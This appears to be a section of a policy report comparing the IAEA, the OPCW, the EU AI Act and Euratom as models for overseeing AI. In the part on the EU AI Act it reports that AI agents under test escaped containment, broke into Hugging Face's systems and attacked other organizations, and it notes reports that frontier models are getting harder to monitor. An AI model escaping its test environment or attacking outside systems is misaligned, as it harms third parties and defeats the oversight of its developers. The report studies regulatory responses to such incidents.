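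Iran replied that the attacks had made access to the bombed sites impossible. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who denied that Iran had been in breach. The attacks are a fair explanation for some of the lost access, but the June 2025 finding concerned undeclared sites and came before the first strike. According to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran was still rejecting unlimited inspections in November 2026, and its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for disrupting the agency's monitoring would reverse cause and effect.

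Iran also reduced its cooperation with the agency after several of the Board's votes, although the bombing makes it hard to say how much the votes contributed. The agency can no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

### What the UN sees

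The IAEA is independent of the UN, and the relationship agreement between them, in force since November 1957, calls it an "autonomous international organization". The UN cannot give the agency orders, but the agency must consider any resolution about it that the General Assembly or one of the UN's councils adopts and, on request, report what it did in response. It also sends its budget to the UN, and the Assembly may make recommendations on the budget's administrative aspects.

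The IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959) reproduces the agreement, which lists the reports that the agency owes:

- a report on its activities to each regular session of the General Assembly
- reports to the Security Council when appropriate, and a notice whenever a question arises that falls within the Council's powers
- reports to the Economic and Social Council and other UN organs on matters that concern them
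- a report to the Security Council and the General Assembly on every case of non-compliance under Article XII.C

The General Conference must approve the agency's reports to the UN, except reports of non-compliance. The Board can therefore send those without waiting for a meeting of every member state.

The UN Secretary-General, or a representative, may attend the Conference and the Board when they discuss matters of common interest. They may speak but not vote. This access is useful because the Board normally meets in private. The UN can also propose items for the agenda. In return, the director-general may attend the General Assembly's plenary meetings for consultation, take part without a vote in its committees and the Economic and Social Council, and address the Security Council if invited.

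The agency may withhold confidential information from the UN, but it must still give the Security Council the information and help that the Council requests for maintaining peace. In the Iranian case, the Council was receiving the director-general's reports well before the referral. One of them, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026), went to the Board and the Council in parallel. The Council already had most of the facts by the September vote, which mainly added a formal finding of breach.

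### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favorably of a similar idea. The IAEA is an obvious precedent because it has persuaded states that distrust each other to open valuable plants to foreign inspectors. Whether a similar agency could work for AI depends first on what its inspectors would look for.

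Nuclear inspectors track physical material. They try to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. A trained AI model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checked the records would find nothing missing. Nuclear work also leaves traces that are hard to remove, such as the particles inspectors found in Iran long after the work had ended. A secret training run may leave no comparable trace once its developers have deleted the records.

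Supporters of the analogy answer that inspectors could count chips. Training a frontier model normally takes many thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, supplies the machines needed to print their finest patterns. An agency could register chips at the factory and check later that they were where their owners claimed. Chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium because they don't occur naturally.

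Counting chips would show where someone could train a dangerous model, but not whether anyone was doing so. The same chips can run a weather forecast or a chatbot, whereas uranium enriched to 60 percent has few civilian uses. Inspectors would need to learn what the chips had computed, perhaps from tamper-resistant logs, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. Barnard and colleagues raised much the same problem about legal nuclear plants in 1946. Chip controls would also become less effective as algorithms improved, and they could do little about a model that someone had copied.

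An AI agency could oversee private companies through their governments, as the IAEA does. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and each state has to make its companies keep records and admit inspectors. Private electricity companies in Japan and elsewhere have worked under this system for decades. This weakens another objection from critics, that companies lead AI development while governments ran the early nuclear programs. An AI agency would still have to hire inspectors who understood the newest systems, in competition with the companies that build them.

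The great powers pose a more serious problem. Nuclear safeguards apply mainly to the states that promised not to build bombs, and the five recognized nuclear powers are largely exempt. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, since the leading developers are there. If it copied the IAEA's Board, both would hold designated seats as the most advanced states. That might persuade them to join, but other members would find the arrangement hard to change later. No state has a veto on the Board, so a simple majority could still find either country in breach, but the case would then go to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

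Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could punish a violator by cutting off supplies, without waiting for the Security Council. This would be a stronger version of the Statute's rule on withdrawing assistance. It could hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would work less well against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and would become less effective against China as Chinese factories improved. Another way around the veto would be for penalties to start automatically unless the Council votes to stop them, as in the 2015 procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran. The permanent members agreed to that procedure for Iran, but they would have to agree that this one could also be used against them.

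The IAEA began with very little to inspect, and its inspection powers grew over decades. Its first safeguards system, in 1961, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. Comprehensive agreements came more than a decade later, after the NPT, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997, forty years after the agency's founding. An AI agency could likewise begin with voluntary reports and trial inspections, so that it had trained staff and tested methods ready if governments later decided to give it more power.

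The IAEA's powers grew in response to political events. The NPT became possible when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that they both wanted fewer nuclear-armed states, and the Additional Protocol followed the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear program. Governments might not agree on AI until a comparable shock, and an AI agency would have much less time to learn from it. Nuclear inspectors spent decades improving their methods while reactors and enrichment plants changed slowly. AI companies release new models every few months, so even a tenth of the time the IAEA took to reach its Additional Protocol would span several generations of AI.

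## The chemical weapons agency and its joint mission with the UN

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has 193 member states and inspects both military sites and private chemical plants. Its founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for every member, without the exemption that the NPT gives great powers. Any member can demand an inspection of any other, and only a very large majority of the agency's council can stop it. In Syria in 2013 and 2014, OPCW staff worked under an official appointed by the UN Secretary-General.

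### The Conference, the Council and the director-general

*The Organization*, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives every member one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year and oversees the other organs. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, its chair delays the vote for 24 hours to seek a compromise, after which a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide.

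An objector therefore gains little by refusing to join a consensus. Some states instead "dissociate" themselves from it, which records their objection but lets the decision stand. Russia did this over the budget in November 2025, according to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), and the United States did it over Iran's election to the Executive Council.

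The Executive Council has 41 members, which serve two-year terms. The Convention divides the seats by region and reserves some of them, "as a rule", for the states with the largest chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of these, for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
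| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 |

Each region is supposed to pick its own members, and the Conference then elects them, usually without a vote. If a region has more candidates than seats, the Conference holds a secret ballot. In November 2025 five Eastern European states competed for three seats, and Russia and Armenia lost to Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine. A year later Russia won only 46 votes and missed a seat for the fourth time in a row, as УНН's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026) reported. Russia presumably has the largest chemical industry in its region, which should "as a rule" give it a seat, but it still lost. A working group on the election rules failed to agree on any recommendation in 2025.

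The Council needs 28 votes, two thirds of all its members, for a substantive decision and 21 for a procedural one. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no, and 14 members can block any substantive decision. This helps to explain why Russia's ambassador objected after the 2026 election that states with shared military and political interests would hold more than a third of the seats, as Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026) reported.

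The Conference elects its chair at the start of each regular session, and in 2025 it chose El Salvador's ambassador. The Council elects a chair from its members, and the Convention does not fix the length of the term. The Conference appoints the director-general on the Council's recommendation, so no single state can veto a candidate. The director-general serves four years and can serve one further term. The Conference appointed Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland without a vote in November 2025, and she took office in July 2026.

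The Convention has no rule on dismissing a director-general. In 2002 the United States campaigned against José Bustani, the first director-general, and a special session of the Conference removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labor tribunal later ruled the removal unlawful.

### What the OPCW can do about a breach

The Convention binds states, and each state must apply the Convention's bans to people and companies through national law. If a state breaks the rules, the Council can ask it to correct the violation by a deadline. The Conference can then suspend some of the state's rights or recommend that other members take collective measures against it. The Conference cannot expel a member, and expulsion would make little sense in a disarmament treaty because it could free the offender from its duties.

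The OPCW's Council must take cases of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. This duty is narrower than the IAEA's, which is to report every breach, and probably harder to trigger, because the Council would need 28 of 41 votes, rather than a simple majority, to decide that a case was grave enough.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

OPCW inspectors routinely visit the plants and stockpiles that states declare. A challenge inspection can cover any other place too, at short notice and at another member's request. The state under suspicion has no right to refuse. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Convention's Article IX, and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its annex on verification, set out the procedure:

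1. The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the director-general at the same time. It must describe the site and the suspected breach, and supply the information behind its suspicion.
2. The director-general checks that the request is complete and picks a team, which cannot include nationals of either state.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope.
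4. The director-general tells the accused state which site the team will visit, at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country.
5. The accused state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and must bring the team there within 36 hours.
6. The two sides can spend up to 72 hours more negotiating the boundary of the site. If they fail to agree, the accused state's version applies, but it must enclose the whole area in the request.
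7. The accused state must let the team inside no later than 108 hours after it arrived in the country. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.
8. The team delivers a preliminary report within 72 hours of its return and a final one some weeks later. The Council reviews whether the state broke the Convention and whether the requesting state abused its right.

Inside the site, the accused state can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, remove papers, limit what the inspectors' samples are tested for, or let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings of their choice. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless. The state may also log off its computers. An AI agency could hardly allow this, since its inspectors would be there to examine the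 computers.

### The vote to stop an inspection

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which means 31 votes. The requesting state and the accused state cannot take part. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so it would go ahead if nine of them did not. The Council's discussions may not delay the team, so opponents cannot block the inspection by prolonging the debate until the 12 hours are over.

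A rule that required the Council to approve inspections first would give very different results. Suppose 20 members favor an inspection, 15 oppose it and 6 abstain. The inspection would fail if it needed the Council's usual 28 votes, or even 21. Under the actual rule it goes ahead, because the opponents are 16 votes short of blocking it.

The nuclear test ban treaty, which has not yet taken effect, requires at least 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an inspection first, so an accused state could escape one if 22 members opposed it, abstained or stayed away. Approved inspectors could stay much longer, up to 130 days according to an analysis on the website of FAS, an American scientists' group. Drafters of AI treaties face the same choice between the two rules.

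### Why no state has requested one

Governments have often accused each other of breaking the Convention, but none has ever requested a challenge inspection. They rarely explain why, so their reasons must be inferred largely from the rules.

A government that requests an inspection has to share its evidence with the OPCW and the Council, whose members may include friends of the accused state. If the evidence came from a spy or an intercepted call, sharing it could expose the source. The inspection could also fail and embarrass the government that requested it. The accused state can have five days (12 hours' notice and then 108 hours) between the first warning and inspectors' entry to an undeclared site. Inspectors can check goods vehicles that leave in that time, but they have no right to search people or private cars. If they found nothing, the accused state would have an official report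 in its favor. The Council could even find the request abusive and consider charging the requesting state for some of the costs.

The accused state might also demand an inspection in return, perhaps of a sensitive military laboratory. A state with suspicions can take the gentler step of asking for an explanation through the Council, which the other state must give within ten days. Disuse probably discourages states further, because after almost thirty years the first request for an inspection would look like an extraordinary accusation. Some officials and analysts have long feared that an unused procedure will stop deterring anyone.

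Syria offered a strong case for a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack on the town of Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a national security law journal article, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Syria and its ally Russia could not have found the 31 votes needed to stop it. But Syria had been misleading inspectors for years, and if it had blocked this team too, the case would probably have gone to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

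### Syria joins, and the Security Council steps in

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Russia and the United States then pressed President Bashar al-Assad's government to join the OPCW and give up its chemical weapons, and it agreed in order to avoid American air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

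The OPCW's Council adopted a plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons on 27 September 2013. It could not yet bind Syria by itself, because the Convention did not take effect for Syria until 14 October. The UN Security Council therefore unanimously passed resolution 2118, also on 27 September, which obliged Syria as a UN member to carry out the OPCW's plan.

Resolution 2118 also authorized other UN members to take, transport and destroy Syria's chemical weapons. They needed this authorization because Syria was too dangerous for most of the weapons to be destroyed there, and the Convention normally forbids any state to acquire or transfer such weapons. The resolution threatened measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would require another vote, which Russia could veto.

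Under the resolution, the OPCW's director-general also began reporting monthly to the Security Council through the UN Secretary-General, and these reports still continued in 2026. In one of them, the OPCW (2026) confirmed that it had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

### The Special Coordinator

The OPCW had experts in chemical weapons but little experience of working in a war. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, therefore proposed a Joint Mission of the OPCW and the UN on 7 October 2013, led by a civilian Special Coordinator. The Security Council authorized it four days later. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), Ban told the Council that he intended to appoint Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch official at the UN's development program, after close consultation with the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet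 Üzümcü.

Kaag worked directly for both men. UN News' *Ban appoints Sigrid Kaag to head up joint OPCW-UN mission in Syria* quotes Ban saying she would oversee everything OPCW and UN staff did on the ground. Her job also included arranging access and security. She was based in Cyprus, where the mission had its support base, and held the rank of under-secretary-general, one of the highest in the UN.

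Kaag had limited authority over the technical work. The Convention forbids OPCW inspectors to take instructions from any government or other outside source, so a purely UN official could not have told them what to find or report. Kaag answered to Üzümcü as well as Ban, which presumably helped make her oversight acceptable. The OPCW's Council kept the power to set deadlines and approve destruction plans, and the two organizations kept separate trust funds for the mission, according to a United Nations (2013) timeline.

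Kaag also could not compel the Syrian government. The OPCW's Council and the Security Council had set its obligations, and only they could change them. When Syria missed deadlines for shipping its chemicals abroad, she could press it to move faster and report the delay, but she could not impose a penalty. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, more than four months late. The mission ended on 30 September 2014 after destroying nearly all of the declared stockpile, though Ynetnews noted continuing concerns that Syria had not declared everything.

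The arrangement shows that a UN appointee can oversee a technical agency's staff without taking over its technical judgments. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Kaag dealt with one country and had a task with a clear end, and the United States and Russia both wanted the mission to succeed. Founders who wanted a permanent UN overseer for an AI agency would do better to put the post in the agency's own treaty, because if the mandate came from the Security Council and needed renewal, any permanent member could veto its renewal.

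### How Syria lost its vote

In 2015 the Security Council created a second joint body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretary-General appointed the head of its three-member panel. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Edmond Mulet of Guatemala took over the post in 2017. The panel blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate.

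OPCW members then turned to the organization's Conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify attackers. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020, on three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017. According to Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine in the other, which hit a hospital.

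In July 2020 the OPCW's Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind these attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. The decision had passed with 29 votes in favor, one more than it needed, 3 against and 9 abstentions.

The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Because the Conference does not count abstentions, 68 votes would have been enough. The motion would have failed by a wide margin if the Conference had counted votes against its whole membership, as the Council does. Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the OPCW. It remained a member with all its duties, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. Newsday reported that no OPCW member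 had received such a sanction before.

The suspension did not make Assad's government cooperate. Having a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government that was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection in the Security Council.

### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. The new government received the OPCW's director-general in February 2025 and promised to cooperate fully. In October, the OPCW Council's decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) praised the new government for giving inspectors "unfettered access", after more than eleven years of obstruction. If weapons were too dangerous to move, the decision let Syria destroy them where inspectors found them, under OPCW verification and without waiting for the Council to approve each plan.

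In May 2026 an OPCW team found a large cache of undeclared munitions in Syria, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, briefed the Security Council on the discovery on 4 June (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta*, 2026). Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but their legal powers were not enough to find the weapons without a government willing to open its sites and records.

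Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that the OPCW's Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure the Council had demanded in 2020 before regaining its rights, but it had not done so. Abdulghany counts 19 of 26 issues still open at the end of June 2026.

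The Conference had made this possible in November 2025 with OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council restore the rights on the basis of progress alone. There was a good case for rewarding a new government that was cleaning up after the old one. But the change weakened the original condition, so the Conference added that its decision set no precedent. Another suspended state could still cite the case.

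Syria regained its vote, but inspections and investigations continue. In September 2026 the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). A lack of money may now be a bigger obstacle than a lack of access. The director-general estimated that the work in Syria would need about 12.3 million euros in extra funding for 2027, and the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

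## The European Union's binding decisions on AI companies

The EU, which has 27 member states, can act against an AI company directly, whereas the OPCW can act against a chemical company only through that company's government. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, examine the models, take them off the European market and fine the companies. It can use these powers without any government's consent, even when the company is American.

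These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. National authorities enforce many of its rules, such as those on software that screens job applicants. The Commission has "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies that develop these models and put them on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must normally keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data.

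Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents as examples. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced.

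### The Commission and its advisers

| Body | Who sits | Who leads | Power over a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One commissioner from each member state | A president, proposed by national leaders and elected by the European Parliament | Demands information, restricts models and imposes fines |
| AI Office | Commission staff | An official appointed by the Commission | Runs cases for the Commission |
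| AI Board | One representative of each member state | One of the representatives | None; it advises |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | One of the experts, appointed by the Commission | None; it can alert the AI Office to a risk |

Commissioners may not take instructions from their own governments. If they vote, 14 of the 27 can pass a decision, so no state has a veto. National leaders can also propose a Commission president without unanimity.

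Governments have more direct influence on the AI Board, but the Board cannot stop a case. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model but does not need its approval. *Article 65*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives each representative a three-year term, renewable once. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote and provides its secretariat.

The Board's chair used to change every six months (MLex, *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head*). Cyprus chaired the March 2026 meeting and Ireland the November one, because each then held the rotating presidency of the EU's council of ministers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board has now endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term. The rules will apply from the Board's next meeting, expected in early March.

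The Commission chooses the panel's experts and appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four fifths of the places for nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and allows at most three experts from each country. An expert may not work for an AI provider during the two-year term.

A majority of the scientific panel, 31 members if all 60 places are full, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the most advanced class. The Commission then "may" use its powers, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, but the panel cannot make it do so. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, "shall" report a breach.

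### How a case against a provider proceeds

A case can begin with an alert, a news report or a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. The AI Office may talk to the provider informally first. If it then uses all its powers, the case proceeds as follows:

1. **Information request.** The Commission asks for documents, sets a deadline and states the fines for false or incomplete answers, as the European Commission's *Article 91* requires. The scientific panel can ask for such a request if a third of its members support it, though the AI Office may refuse.
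2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can examine the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the source code.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter there.
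4. **Preliminary findings.** Before imposing a fine, the Commission tells the provider what it believes went wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can see the evidence.
5. **Fine.** The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure is also a ground for a fine.
6. **Court review.** The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. They can cancel or reduce the fine, but they can also increase it.

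The European Commission can fine a provider for failing to carry out a corrective measure under *Article 93*, so these measures are binding even though the article uses the word "request".

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, allows the Commission to access a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. These powers go much further than those in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the inspected state may log off its computers.

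The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach. The Act's articles on evaluations, corrective measures and fines do not mention interim bans, so a provider that received one would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not grant.

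### What a fine could cost

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, because 3 percent of that turnover is only €6 million. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so an actual fine could be far lower.

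Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favors companies that are growing quickly. If the larger company's sales doubled to €40 billion in the year of the decision, the maximum fine of €600 million would be 1.5 percent of its current sales. Exclusion from the EU market could cost more. If a fifth of the company's original €20 billion in sales came from the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it €4 billion in sales, more than six times the maximum fine.

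### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of these powers arose shortly before they took effect. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that the attack came from agents it was testing internally, which ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

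Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also asked providers of the most advanced models about systemic risk.

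In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the attacks. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

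By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has used only the first of its powers, requesting information, on these incidents, at least in public. Three campaign groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to ensure it uses the others if necessary. They also want the EU to verify what providers report, because the strictest duties in the Act now depend largely on the providers' own declarations.

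### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The companies have a serious legal defense. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of models that are not yet on the market, and both attacks happened during tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. The legislators wanted to let companies experiment without meeting every rule first, and presumably expected tests to stay inside the laboratory.

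However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawyers disagree about whether a test counts as real-world testing when the model escapes and attacks real systems. The Commission could argue that it does, because the effects on Hugging Face were real. OpenAI could answer that the term means a test deliberately run outside the laboratory, and that it had intended to keep this one inside. OpenAI's reading is the more natural one, though it would reward a company for failing to contain its model.

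The Commission has a better argument that avoids the exception. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess the risks of developing them as well as of selling or using them. One of the two OpenAI models had been released, so the Commission could examine whether OpenAI had met this duty for that model. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

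This argument would not apply to a company that kept its most dangerous model entirely in-house. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Some lawmakers are discussing whether to extend the Act to the testing phase. An international agency would face the same problem if its treaty covered only released models, since a model can do damage before release.

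Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

### Why the decisions have legal force

The European Commission's fines on AI companies are enforceable under national law. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without a vote in the national parliament. The Court of Justice established in 1963 that people and companies can rely on EU law in national courts, a principle called direct effect. If a company refuses to pay a fine, the Commission can have national authorities collect it. They may check that the Commission's decision is genuine, but they cannot reconsider whether the company deserved the fine.

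The shared court also protects companies. They can challenge the Commission before judges who are independent of it, and courts in every member state must follow the same interpretation of the law. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has a court where companies can appeal. Founders of an AI agency with power over companies would probably need to create one, since few governments would let foreign officials fine their companies without a right of appeal.

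The EU's influence over American companies depends mostly on its market of about 450 million people. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but its offices, engineers and computers may all be elsewhere. The EU can make the provider choose between following the rules and losing European customers, but it cannot seize a data center in Texas. Some companies do keep products out of the EU, at least for a time. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its new AI models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

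The American government can also put pressure on the EU. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission can act without American consent, but it has to consider how the US government might respond.

The EU is hard to copy because its members spent decades building a common market and accepting a common court before they gave the Commission powers over AI. The United States and China share no such court. Other countries could still threaten to restrict access to their markets, and one proposal would use market access as a sanction between states.

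### Euratom's inspectors

The EU's members had already accepted supranational inspectors for a dangerous technology through the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which began work in 1958. Euratom has its own treaty but shares the EU's institutions. Its inspectors work for the Commission and check that companies use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared.

Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives the Commission's inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people they need to see. If someone refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order to compel the inspection, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. Neither the IAEA nor the AI Office has a comparable power. The AI Act's articles on information requests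 and evaluations do not mention entering a company's premises, so if a provider refused access to a model, the Commission would have to rely on fines and market restrictions.

Under Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can also punish a company directly. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, take away nuclear material, or put the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Germany that had mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States, under outside management. The company sued, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993.

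Euratom slightly resembles the authority that American consultants designed in 1946, because it legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants. But companies that lawfully hold the material may use it as they wish, within the safety and inspection rules, so Euratom's ownership is much weaker than the monopoly the consultants planned.

Euratom's inspectors cannot follow material into military use, so their inspections exclude France's nuclear weapons. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. In both cases, European governments accepted supranational control of civilian companies but kept control of their armed forces. An AI agency that also had to inspect military projects would need a power that even the EU's members have not granted.

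### The Council of Europe's convention

Europe has also produced a treaty on AI with very weak enforcement. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The convention legally requires governments that ratify it to make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

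The convention's plenary, the Conference of the Parties, can discuss how the treaty is working, make recommendations and help parties settle disputes amicably. It cannot fine anyone or order a government to change a law. Each party must set up its own national oversight of AI and report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. A government can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same aims, which leaves it a great deal of freedom.

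The convention's research exemption is clearer than the AI Act's in one respect. Like the Act, the convention exempts systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could more easily apply this wording to a model that escaped from a test, because it would not need to decide whether the test was a real-world one.

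The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In its first year more than a dozen states and the EU signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but none had ratified it by September 2025. The convention could attract countries that would never accept the Commission's powers, partly because its requirements are much less demanding.

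### What the UN sees

The AI Act gives the UN no part in oversight. The Commission does not have to report to the UN, and the UN has no representative on the AI Board or the scientific panel. The Board's permanent observers are the EU's data protection supervisor and the three non-EU countries in the EU's single market. The Board can invite other experts to particular meetings, so a UN official could perhaps attend as a guest. Otherwise, the UN would learn about a case from whatever the Commission published.

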